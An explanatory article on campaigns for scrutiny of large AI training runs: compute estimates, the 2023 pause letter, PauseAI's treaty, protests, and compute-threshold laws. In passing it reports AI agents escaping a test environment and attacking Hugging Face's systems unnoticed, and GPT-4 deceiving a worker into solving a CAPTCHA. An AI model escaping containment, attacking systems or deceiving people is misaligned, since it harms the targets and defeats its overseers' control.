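# Campaigns and petitions for scrutiny of large-scale AI training compute

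## What the campaigns demand and why they aim at computing power

Campaigns for scrutiny of AI training compute ask governments and companies to monitor, limit or stop the largest computations used to develop AI. The first to reach a wide public was an open letter of March 2023, which asked developers for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The Future of Life Institute, the think tank that organised the letter, wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors" and did not affect other AI research or systems already on the market. Later campaigns have asked for reports on large training runs, an international ceiling on their size, a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains), or a halt to data centre construction.

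Most of these demands depend in some way on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

### Training, inference and the machines

A model such as GPT-4 is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run sets the parameters. The computer feeds the network pieces of data (for a language model, mostly text), measures how badly the network predicts what comes next, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model on a new input, for example to answer a question or write a program.

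One training run takes far more computation than one inference. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, cite figures for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, of about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations for training and 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> for a single inference, a trillion times fewer. But a popular model serves hundreds of millions of people, so the total computation used for inference becomes large. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report company estimates that put inference at 60% of machine-learning energy use at Google and 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. Those estimates are several years old, though Sastry and colleagues expected inference's share to rise with consumer use.

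Both kinds of work run on AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors that do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. A well-known example, Nvidia's H100, cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. An accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. A cluster is a group of accelerators with fast links between them, so that they can work on one job. A data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters, with its power supply and cooling. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and cost $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Most data centres also do ordinary computing unrelated to AI, which matters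 for any demand that targets the building.

### How to calculate training compute

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Pistillo and colleagues compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. Rules can use either measure. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training runs and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for computing clusters.

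For a run on known hardware, the calculation is a single multiplication:

training compute = accelerators × peak FLOP/s per accelerator × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak performance that the chips reach in practice. It stays well below 100% because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s (roughly an H100), would perform 100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. It would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 250,000 seconds (about 3 days), 10<sup>26</sup> in about 29 days, and about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 100 days. At the H100's release price, the chips alone would cost $3.4 billion. Sastry and colleagues use a figure of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip H100 server, so the whole cluster would need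 about 128 megawatts, excluding cooling.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The example cluster could do that in six days. OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days with 2022 hardware, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Epoch's largest estimate is about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. That run would occupy the example cluster for nearly five months.

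Grok 4 is the largest known training run, though larger undisclosed runs may exist. Epoch AI still listed it as the record in a summary that links to data from July 2026. According to the same summary, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If one developer had kept to that rate, a run a year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. This figure is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any particular model. At least one prominent model departed from the trend. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reported that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a broad mass of data.

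Developers often don't disclose their hardware details, so outsiders have to estimate training compute in other ways. One method uses the size of the model and of its training data. For language models that use all their parameters on every input, a standard rule is six operations per parameter per token (a word or fragment of a word). Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure. Where a developer has disclosed neither hardware nor data, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size is tolerable for a chart of trends but awkward for a law with a fixed threshold, since a model estimated at 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could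 easily be on either side of 10<sup>26</sup>.

There is also no agreed standard for what to include in a compute total, so two honest totals for the same model can differ. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run and leave out failed attempts and later refinement. Pistillo and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

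Larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%, according to an Epoch analysis cited in *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Runs cannot keep getting longer forever, and Epoch AI expects that an end to this trend could slow overall growth after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta alone could perform 23 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. Those runs would total about 4.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, close to the compute used to train Grok 4.

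### Why campaigners chose compute

A campaign to restrain the most capable AI systems needs a way to identify them, preferably before they exist. The open letter referred to systems "more powerful than GPT-4" and asked for the tracking of "large pools of computational capability". Critics immediately asked what "more powerful" meant. The Future of Life Institute answered that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. This answer relies on the finding that language models improve smoothly and predictably as compute, data and parameters increase together. Whether compute is an equally good proxy for danger is a separate question, related to the demand for oversight.

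Campaigns focus on computing power mainly because it can be estimated before training begins. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, but a developer has to decide how many accelerators to reserve, and for how long, before the run starts. The multiplication above turns those figures into an estimate of total compute, which a regulator with access to the cluster's records can check during the run. For people who fear what a finished model might do, a warning that arrives after training is of limited use. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of AI need rules on development beside them, because a single copy of a model runs on comparatively little hardware, thieves can steal the parameters, and a developer may use a dangerous model internally without releasing it.

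Data, algorithms and skilled people are harder to control than computing power. Once data or algorithms are published, anyone can easily copy them, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Skilled people are difficult to count, and their civil liberties limit how far a government can control them. An accelerator is a physical object in one place. When one person is using it, others can't, and its owner can disconnect any user.

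Cost is another reason to aim at computing power. The most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and that figure has been growing 2.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026. Because so few organisations can spend on this scale, a compute threshold near the top of the range would cover a handful of rich companies but not universities, start-ups or hobbyists, which makes it easier to defend politically and to apply in practice.

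Large computing sites can also be detected from outside. Researchers at Epoch AI find them using satellite images and building permits. By September 2026 their database covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is a remarkable share for an outside organisation without powers of inspection, but more than half remains unaccounted for. Satellite images also don't show whether the machines in a building are training a model or answering customers' questions. Finding that out requires the owner's cooperation.

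The last reason is that only a few companies supply the hardware. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading accelerators, whoever designs them. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build, and three firms make most of the specialised memory. Nvidia's designs supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025. With so few suppliers, a small group of governments could in principle decide who gets the hardware, and the United States has already tried this with its export controls against China. But Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total. Huawei also builds its own accelerators through a separate manufacturing chain. A determined state could therefore probably still get chips despite such controls.

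Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, wrote as analysts and did not endorse any particular restriction. They warn that careless controls on compute could expose private data or concentrate power among those who administer them, and that training spread across many sites could be harder to detect.

### Five demands and how they differ

The campaigns' demands differ in what they restrict and in what would end the restriction, though people often treat them all as calls to "stop AI". The cluster of 100,000 accelerators illustrates these differences.

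Oversight does not initially forbid or halt training, so it needs no rule for when training may resume. A law sets a compute threshold, such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and requires a developer whose run will cross it to report the run or test the model. The example cluster would cross the threshold on day 29. Its owner would know this in advance and could continue the run as long as it met these requirements.

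A pause would temporarily bar the owner from training above the chosen threshold, but would still allow inference and smaller training runs. Training could resume on a set date, as with the six months proposed in the 2023 letter, or once some condition is met, though a condition nobody can meet would make the pause a ban in practice.

A compute cap forbids any training run that uses more than a fixed amount of compute. With a cap at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the example run would have to stop on the third day, even if the model were harmless. A cap has no set end date, though the states that agreed to it could later raise or lower it.

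A ban on superintelligence restricts what a training run may produce, so counting the run's operations can't show whether it breaks the ban. Somebody has to judge beforehand what the run is likely to produce. Under the best-known version, the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, the prohibition would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely.

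A data-centre moratorium restricts construction, so developers could still train models without limit on existing clusters but could not get planning permission for larger ones. It also affects much more than frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A moratorium ends on a set date or when lawmakers have passed the protections its sponsors want, which often concern electricity, water or jobs.

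Prominent campaigns, bills and proposals, by date:

| Date | Organiser | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Six-month pause on training above GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | PauseAI | International pause on the most powerful models |
| July 2023 | Gillian Hadfield and colleagues | National registry of large models |
| October 2023 | Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | Global compute cap |
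| February 2024 | Scott Wiener, California state senator | Safety duties above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Ban on superintelligence |
| November 2025 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Compute cap by international agreement |
| December 2025 | Food & Water Watch and over 230 other groups | US moratorium on new data centres |
| March 2026 | Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Federal moratorium on new AI data centres |

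## Pausing training: the 2023 open letter and the protest movement after it

A temporary stop to training is the oldest of the five demands. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI developers to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

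The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to "include all key actors", but they didn't name those actors or say how to verify the pause. If the companies couldn't arrange one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers could meanwhile keep working on existing models, for example to make them more accurate or easier to understand. The signatories also wanted lasting measures, including new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and tracking of large pools of computing power.

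The signatories took one of their arguments from OpenAI, which had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now."

Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the open letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Most signatories first saw it when the institute invited them to sign. More than 1,100 people had signed by the evening of 28 March, according to *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported the letter's launch.

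Somebody shared the letter on social media before the agreed launch date, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The institute says it has since verified that the names at the top of the list are genuine. Its website has shown a total of 31,810 signatures, but that total is less reliable than the prominent names.

### What "more powerful than GPT-4" covers

A developer who wanted to comply would have had trouble telling which training runs to stop. Nine days after the letter's date, the institute restated the demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test from the letter's. It also suggested a compute threshold but did not specify a number.

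If the line had been set at GPT-4's own training compute, about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, Llama 3.1 would have been well above it at 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, although Meta offered that model as a rival to the GPT-4 family, not a leap beyond it. Wrongly stopping such a model would lose a company some business. The same line would have let through DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, even though it beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the six-operations rule gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's total. As training methods improve, any fixed line lets through increasingly strong models.

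Further training of an existing model is even harder to cover with a compute threshold. OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 further to reason at length or use other software. This might have added only a few per cent to the original compute, and the result would clearly have been more powerful than GPT-4. A threshold for single training runs would miss this, while a threshold for a model's total compute would include even a trivial update.

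PauseAI, a protest group that the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in May 2023, defines "more powerful than GPT-4" more carefully. Its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) includes any model that has more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in training, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. It exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The compute threshold is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so a repeat of GPT-4's training run would exceed it. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion total parameters, would fall below both numerical thresholds. Only the criterion on expected capabilities could cover it, and that depends on a forecast made before training. The developer is best placed to make that forecast and has a strong incentive to make it low.

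### Whether safety work is falling behind

The case for a pause combines three claims: that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than people are learning to control them, that a pause would provide useful time, and that all the relevant developers can be made to comply.

In 2023 many critics rejected the idea of runaway AI capability. In a comment on the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Mark Alfano complained of an "embarrassing amount of AI-hype". He argued that language models depend on human writing and that developers had nearly used up the supply, so the models were not about to automate every job. A graduate student in the same discussion thought that chatbots only appeared to have goals, and that this appearance depended on the user's prompt and vanished when the session ended. The student therefore saw no need to fear that a chatbot would form plans against people.

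The institute conceded that it might be wrong about how close human-level AI was, but it pointed to abuses that were already possible: researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could design new biochemical weapons, and OpenAI had found in its own tests that GPT-4 could trick a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep machines out.

Later events have damaged the graduate student's argument in particular. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted days, and OpenAI didn't know about it until Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Nobody had asked for this coordinated behaviour, and it lasted far longer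 than a chat. It is what one would expect to see if control were lagging behind capability, though it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

Some of the people responsible for controlling AI agree that this work is lagging. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for hidden flaws in its models' goals, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals match human ones. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, a personal judgement that nobody can check. His statement about the missing plan carries more weight, since he would be among the first to know of one.

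Other critics accepted that AI was dangerous but thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Within days of the letter's release, they published a statement against it, arguing that talk of future digital minds distracted people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. Alfano feared losing control to the ultra-wealthy, "such as Musk and other signatories", more than losing it to AI. His concern about Musk had some basis, since Musk's own company later trained Grok 4.

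The institute replied that people can work on both kinds of harm, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against present harms. This answers the charge of indifference, but the pause would have left every existing model on the market, so it offered nothing to people those models had already harmed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, refused to sign the letter because he thought the six-month pause it called for was too little. He wrote in TIME that if anybody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects every human being to die shortly afterwards.

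### What the time would be worth

Six months was very little time for the work the signatories proposed. A commenter at Daily Nous thought their list of new institutions would take six years. The institute acknowledged that the reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" but wrote that a pause could help create the political will for them.

The historical model for the pause was the moratorium on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Biologists called for a halt to certain experiments in July 1974, met at Asilomar in California seven months later, and agreed on rules under which most of the work could resume. This shows that a short voluntary pause can succeed. But the biologists were mostly academics in a small field, with no customers or investors waiting. They also already had some idea of what the precautions would be, such as sealed laboratories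 and weakened bacteria, while AI developers have no comparable list for a system more intelligent than themselves.

Later advocates have asked for much more time. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Semafor reported that the group wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition to superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so" rather than the single year he now expects. Kokotajlo argues that delay gives society more time to solve the problems.

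It is uncertain whether researchers could solve these problems during a pause. Safety research consists largely of experiments on models, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in models that a pause would forbid. But nobody fully understands existing models, and researchers could still study them during a pause. A pause would probably help most with problems that appear in today's systems, such as agents that break out of their test environments, and least with problems that only a superintelligence would have.

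The most technical objection is that a pause in training would not stop factories from making chips. Developers would keep buying them to serve customers and could switch them to training on the day the pause ended. Meanwhile, researchers would keep improving algorithms through small experiments. The next large model could then be a sudden leap beyond the last, with no intermediate models to show people what to expect. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, makes a similar argument.

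Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much larger training runs could be after a pause. More and faster chips account for 67% of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. If chip supply kept to this trend, hardware alone would multiply the possible size of a run by 5<sup>0.67</sup>, or about 2.9, each year. A developer could then start a run 1.7 times as large as its previous one after a six-month pause, or about 8.6 times as large after two years, without making the run any longer. For comparison, Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4.

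The hardware objection is therefore weak against the six-month pause in the 2023 letter, but much stronger against a pause of several years. Even then, the stored-up chips wouldn't put developers ahead of where they would have been without the pause, because the old trend would have given them a 25-fold increase over the same two years. Every large model would still arrive later. The danger is in lifting a long pause all at once. Governments could avoid it by raising the permitted size of training runs in stages, with tests after each stage, or by also limiting the supply of chips, but the 2023 letter provides for neither.

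### Whether those who stop lose to those who do not

Andrew Sepielli, another philosopher who commented at Daily Nous, argued that some developers and regulators would take the letter seriously and others would ignore it. The letter might therefore persuade the people who respond to warnings to fall behind, when they are the ones who ought to be ahead in AI.

The institute answered that six months wasn't long enough for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a leader that stops for six months forgoes a roughly 2.2-fold increase in the size of its largest run. A developer with a one-year lead would still be ahead after that, but one with a three-month lead would not. The reply also creates a problem for the rest of the case, because any pause long enough for the safety work would also be long enough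 for developers who cheat to win, unless somebody can stop them.

Developers describe the pressure in much the same way. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They wanted the US government to support tools for slowing development in the future, but did not ask for a pause now.

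Competitive pressure to keep training can arise in two different situations. In the first, each of two developers would most like to be the only one still training. Each gains by breaking an agreement to pause, so neither can rely on the other's promise without inspections. In the second, each would prefer a joint pause to any other outcome and keeps training only because it fears the other will. The obstacle is then mistrust, and a believable promise from both could be enough. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute assumed that the companies were in the second situation and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure.

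Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, built a campaign on the same assumption. In 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to press its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to commit conditionally to a halt. Trazzi told the magazine Dazed that he had looked for something Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks". His group, Stop the AI Race, has since made the same demand of every major developer. It wants each chief executive to promise in public that the company will pause its frontier work, provided that all the other major developers credibly do so too.

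Hassabis has come close to accepting the demand. Asked in a January 2026 interview about a collective pause, he replied "I think so", according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). Such an answer commits him to little, however, because a chief executive who gives the pledge doesn't have to pause until every rival has given it too. One refusal in China or California would free them all. The demand also leaves open what would make a rival's pause credible. If all the pledges did come in, they would at least show that companies had been racing out of fear, though not whether anyone was cheating.

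### PauseAI's treaty

PauseAI thinks individual governments should act now, above all those of the United States or California, where nearly all the leading companies are. But it accepts the race argument against long unilateral pauses, and doesn't expect a country or company to risk its competitive position for long while others carry on. So it wants a summit to produce a treaty that every member state of the United Nations would sign.

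The treaty would create an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would have to approve model releases and any new training run above a certain size. PauseAI gives the example of one billion parameters, which is very low. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for compute-efficient training, training such a model takes 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in three and a half days at 40% utilisation. Universities and hobbyists train models of this size, and regulating them would remove one of the main attractions of compute rules, which is that they apply to few developers.

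The treaty would forbid training models above the GPT-4 line unless developers can guarantee safety, and even then PauseAI would require strong democratic control. Inspectors could look for illegal runs by tracking chips, monitoring electricity use and visiting data centres and chip factories, and rewards could encourage whistleblowers. PauseAI concedes that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case "we should never allow training of such systems". "Guaranteed" is a stricter standard than the "reasonable doubt" of the 2023 letter. Engineers estimate the risks of aircraft and reactors and keep them low, but they don't guarantee safety in this sense, so PauseAI's pause, taken literally, would probably never end.

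PauseAI warns in the proposal that a pause "can backfire if it is not done properly". The hardware objection describes one way this could happen, and the long-term part of the proposal contains a possible answer. PauseAI expects the cost of training to keep falling until someone could train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. To prevent this, it says governments should consider limiting advances in chip design, lithography and new kinds of hardware, such as quantum computers. It says they should also consider restricting the publication of more efficient training algorithms, using the same means they already use against illegal pornography.

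These measures would slow the build-up of hardware and knowledge during a long pause. They would also affect far more people than the pause itself, because faster chips benefit all computing. Restrictions on publishing algorithms would be as hard to enforce as those on RSA encryption. PauseAI offers the measures only as policies to consider, but without something similar, a pause that lasts until safety is certain would become harder to enforce every year.

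### From a dozen protesters to a national walkout

PauseAI's early protests were tiny. It organised events at seven locations in six countries for 21 October 2023, and in May 2024 about a dozen people stood outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, according to KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause*. A 2025 protest against Google DeepMind drew about 60 people. Its organisers accused the company of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the risk assessment it had promised.

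On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched through London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026), whose British branch organised the march with other groups, called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. The marchers demanded that the chief executives of leading AI companies publicly support a pause in the development of advanced AI, as a first step towards binding international regulation. Another organiser, Pull the Plug, campaigns against the harm that current AI products do. The march thus brought together critics of present harms and people who fear extinction, who had quarrelled over the letter in 2023.

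San Francisco's protests soon outgrew London's. By Trazzi's count, nearly 200 people joined a Stop the AI Race march there in March 2026. About 400 joined another on 11 July that went past OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The marchers' signs and complaints covered rents, layoffs, the environment and weapons of mass destruction, but the official demand was still Trazzi's conditional pledge. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he came because he admired the precision of the demand, and that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

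PauseAI UK marched in London again in November 2026 and called for a pause and tighter regulation. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak put the turnout at "hundreds", which is too vague to compare with February's.

The action held in the most places was the "Freeze AI" walkout of 20 October 2026, which took place in more than 50 US cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, citing France 24. Its organiser, Irreplaceable, is a non-profit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, and it launched that August, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race. Some gatherings were small. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's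 office, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported that dozens of students came out at one New York state college.

The walkout's slogan was "Freeze AI Now". Organisers wanted a pause on new AI development until the public has more say in how people use the technology, a share of its economic benefits and stronger safety protections, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. The 2023 letter asked for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, whereas this demand covers all new AI development and sets no compute threshold. Two of its three conditions for resuming don't concern whether a model is safe, so a developer could not resume work just by proving its next model harmless.

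Local groups adapted the demand freely. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported that the Denver organiser wanted a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres. Students in Florida talked mainly about surveillance. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) quoted a teachers' union leader at the Massachusetts State House calling for "educators, not ed-tech". A loose slogan makes it easier to turn people out in 50 places in one day, but it leaves sympathetic legislators to work out what to put in a bill.

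Irreplaceable is modelled on the campaign for a nuclear freeze. On 12 June 1982 a million people gathered in New York's Central Park and, in its account, "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) also looked to that movement for lessons in *Freeze AI!*. The nuclear campaigners asked for a mutual freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons together. They made it mutual to answer people who feared that America would disarm alone. Trazzi's conditional pledge includes a similar condition, but the demand of the October walkout, as its organisers state it, does not.

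The omission matters more in the lawsuit that followed. In November 2026 Irreplaceable's education fund, Public Citizen and two other groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. The groups argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by knowingly building systems that could cause a catastrophe. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the fund, wants frontier development frozen until the technology is "under control" and Americans have "a say and a stake in its future". A complete win for the groups would bind five American companies and leave DeepSeek free to continue.

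## Oversight without a halt: tracking training runs and preparing to slow them

The signatories of the 2023 letter on the Future of Life Institute's website asked for a six-month pause and for longer-lasting "oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and large pools of computational capability". Under this second demand, developers could keep training, but governments would know who was training what, on which machines, and what the finished models could do.

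Officials could track training runs through registration, reporting and audits. With registration, a developer puts a model or a computing site on an official list. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and colleagues proposed a national registry of large models in July 2023, mainly so that officials would know which models existed and who was responsible for them. With reporting, the developer sends in information, such as test results or accounts of accidents. In an audit, an outsider checks whether that information is true. Before a training run, when there is no model to test, auditors can examine the developer's security and its plans for the run.

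To delay a dangerous training run, a government needs more than knowledge of it. It also needs legal power over the developer and some assurance that rivals will wait too. In the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies began to campaign for the ability to delay runs, which they called pacing. Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of frontier development, which may mean slowing it without stopping it.

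### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly answered the demand to know with compute thresholds. The main laws and bills are:

| Law or bill | Line | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, testing, incident reports | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training cost | Safety plan before training, yearly audits | Vetoed |
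| US Senate S. 5616 (2024) | Computing capacity of a data centre | Supervision by a new federal office | Lapsed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Published reports, incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Safety plan, incident reports, registration | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Senate S. 2938 (2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Federal testing before deployment | Not passed |
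| US House H.R. 9925 (2026) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Risk disclosure, outside audits, incident reports | Not passed, under revision |

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan the size of a run in advance, the notice should normally arrive before training ends. The developer then has to test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's parameters from theft. It can argue to the Commission that the model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of a smaller model if the model is capable enough. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3%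 of their worldwide turnover.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have applied earlier, requiring developers to have a written safety plan and a way to shut a model down before they began training it. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, co-sponsored the bill, and Elon Musk supported it. OpenAI, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought a size threshold could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous.

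A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a new bill from Scott Wiener, who had written the earlier bill. It keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but relies mainly on disclosure. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law doesn't let the state stop a training run. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that already followed European or federal rules as compliant.

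The duty to report on internal use has seemed more important since the attack on Hugging Face. One of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A law that applied only to released models would not have covered that prototype.

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought New York's RAISE Act close to the California law, but the act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill made its sponsor, Alex Bores, an early target of Leading the Future, a political fund with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 the fund announced it would spend against him in his race for Congress.

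Congress hasn't passed a threshold of its own. The strictest pending bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would still let a developer train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer could not deploy the model until it had joined a Department of Energy testing programme and handed over whatever the department asked for, including the model's parameters if necessary. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

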